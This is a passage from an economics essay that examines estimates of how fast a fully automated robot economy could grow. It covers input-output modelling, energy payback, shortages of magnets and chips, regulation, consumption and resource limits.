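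Binder's range is much less secure than his first estimate. Economists measured how readily firms replace labour with equipment when wages change a little, and Binder applies their results to a fall of over 90%. Cheap, short-lived machines might also be too imprecise for some jobs. A loosely built excavator can still dig, but a gear grinder built that way can't make gears accurate to a few micrometres.

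Power also limits growth, because a power system can't grow faster than it recovers the energy used to build it. Today's large solar installations take about a year to recover that energy. Binder has sketched a much lighter system, with panels and storage designed to last only a year, that would take about ten days. Allowing for its factories and delivery times, the system could double in ten days to a month. It relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder also thinks that robots and chips, with their long supply chains, might limit growth more than power would.

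Falling costs could speed up growth further. Forethought assumes that halving the cost of building robots doubles their growth rate, and estimates that costs would halve with every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three last a year each. The next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. The total time never exceeds six years, however many doublings there are, so the pattern has to break down at some point.

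Forethought uses animal reproduction to estimate an upper limit on growth speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But rats don't have to make chips or steel, and they eat complex molecules that other organisms have already made, much as von Neumann's kinematic machine picked finished parts out of a sea. Rats show that a complicated machine can physically copy itself quickly when complex inputs are available, but they are a poor guide to how fast an industry that starts from ore could grow.

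### What the averages hide

The US tables have no separate entry for strain wave gears or rare-earth magnets. They group strain wave gears into a larger gear industry that also makes much cruder gearboxes, so the model treats an extra dollar of robot gears the same as an extra dollar of conveyor gears. Binder's robot industry is a weighted average of the machinery, electronics, car and electrical equipment industries.

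This is reasonable for estimating total needs. If robots cost about as much as cars and contain similar materials, their factories probably need similar amounts of steel and power. But an average can't show that one part is missing. An economy with plenty of ordinary gear cutters and no precision grinders looks almost the same in the tables as one with both.

Trade adds to the problem, because Binder treats the economy as closed, with no exports, and assumes that it can make every input, including goods that America now imports, by American methods. In this model, replacing magnets from China causes no difficulty, because a broad domestic industry expands to supply them. Binder also assumes that the know-how for sintering magnets or setting up a thread grinder is available everywhere from the start.

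The calculation therefore assumes that robots can complete the production loop, and estimates how fast the loop could then grow. The method has a good record in forecasting materials. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. But that forecast was for an economy that still had human workers and already made all the products involved.

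### When an outside part runs short

Suppose that robots can make everything except one part, such as a magnet or a chip, and that outside suppliers deliver enough of it for *S* robots a year. While robots are few, this limit has no effect. If their number *N* grows at a rate *g*, they build *gN* new robots a year, so the supply runs short when *gN* = *S*, or at

*N* = *S* / *g*.

If the robot fleet doubles every year, its continuous growth rate *g* is ln 2, or about 0.693 per year. With enough parts for 500,000 robots a year, the parts supply starts to limit growth when the fleet reaches 500,000 / 0.693, or about 720,000 robots. A fleet of 16,000 would reach that size in about five and a half years.

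From then on, the fleet grows by 500,000 a year however many robots it contains. The table compares the two paths.

| Years after the limit takes effect | Doubling continues | Outside supply stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 million | 0.72 million |
| 1 | 1.4 million | 1.2 million |
| 3 | 5.8 million | 2.2 million |
| 5 | 23 million | 3.2 million |
| 10 | 740 million | 5.7 million |

The gap is hard to notice in the first year, but after ten years the fleet with the fixed supply is less than a hundredth the size of the other. Even this overstates the fixed-supply fleet, because it ignores the need to replace worn-out robots. If robots last five years on average and nobody recovers the outside part from old ones, the fleet levels off at 5 years × 500,000 robots a year = 2.5 million robots.

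Doubling the supply of the part, or halving the amount in each robot, delays the limit by only one year. A stockpile for a million extra robots would keep the doubling going for just under two years after deliveries became too small. A higher closure ratio doesn't help as long as the part is still missing.

Outside suppliers would expand too, but if their output doubled only every two years, robot production would eventually slow to the same rate. To keep doubling every year, the robots would have to make the suppliers' parts themselves, help the suppliers expand just as fast, or use designs that don't need those parts. Production could keep growing with ferrite magnets and simpler gears, which would make the robots somewhat worse, but there is no comparable substitute for chips.

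### Chip plants, governments and demand

Advanced chips are the most serious practical objection. A new chip plant takes about three years to build. If demand doubles every year, it grows eightfold in that time, so chipmakers would always need seven times their current capacity under construction. For factories that take six months to build, the figure is only about 40% of current capacity.

Binder, commenting on a forum as djbinder, doubts that chips would be the bottleneck. They make up only a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build far more chip plants in advance. He admits that he hasn't looked into this in detail, and that a chip shortage might not show up in the tables because chips are counted within a larger industry. He also accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher than he assumes could slow growth considerably, although he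 expects such costs to fall quickly. His argument holds if money can buy more chip plants. It is weaker for the first few doublings, when the makers of lithography machines would be short of parts and skilled people. Older chips could work in robots' joints, but the AI that controls the robots would probably need newer ones.

Governments could also forbid or delay the expansion. Binder expects regulation to slow it but not stop it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would make any country that allowed it much richer. That would be true of a country with its own complete production loop. Until a country has one, the few countries that supply chips, magnets or precision machines could refuse to sell to it, as China's export controls showed on a small scale.

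Consumption would slow this growth, because output that people consume can't be reinvested, and Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. In Binder's calculation, an economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months. Some people doubt that anyone would want so much output, but he notes that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At that rate, reaching this level would take about five and a half years. After that, he expects competition to keep investment high. If one of two equal countries reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. This explains well why growth would be fast in an arms race, but it is a weaker reason to expect such growth in a peaceful world.

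Resources could also run short. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it currently uses to produce 30 times as much. An economy that doubled every 14 months would grow 30-fold in less than six years. Forethought replies that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes and mined more efficiently. A commenter on Forethought's note objects that limited land did hold populations back for most of history. Binder's figures support Forethought on metals, but the critics are right that an economy 30 times as large couldn't meet its energy needs just by burning more oil.

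### Automation that nobody has tried

Every estimate here assumes robots that can do all physical work, which nobody has yet built. According to Binder, most economists have declined to study what would happen if such robots existed, usually because they reject the premise. Trammell and Korinek do study it, and find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research, whereas automating research alone might not.

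*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the usual definition of explosive growth, which is growth of more than 30% a year in world output. It reviews the arguments and concludes that high confidence in such growth is unwarranted, partly because the forecasts apply economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. Binder's calculation is open to the same criticism because it assumes that machinery can grow to 16 times its present share of the economy with the same methods and the same costs per dollar of output. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

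Automation could also stop short of replacing everyone. *Toward deep automation* argues that manufacturers could cut labour deeply without robots as capable as people, if AI learned to design and build specialised production machines. It regards the rare, awkward jobs as the hardest to automate and the least important. Those jobs add little to costs, but they would matter more as output grew. If people still had to do one task in 20 and production doubled every year, that task would occupy the entire human workforce in little more than four years, even if everyone could do it.
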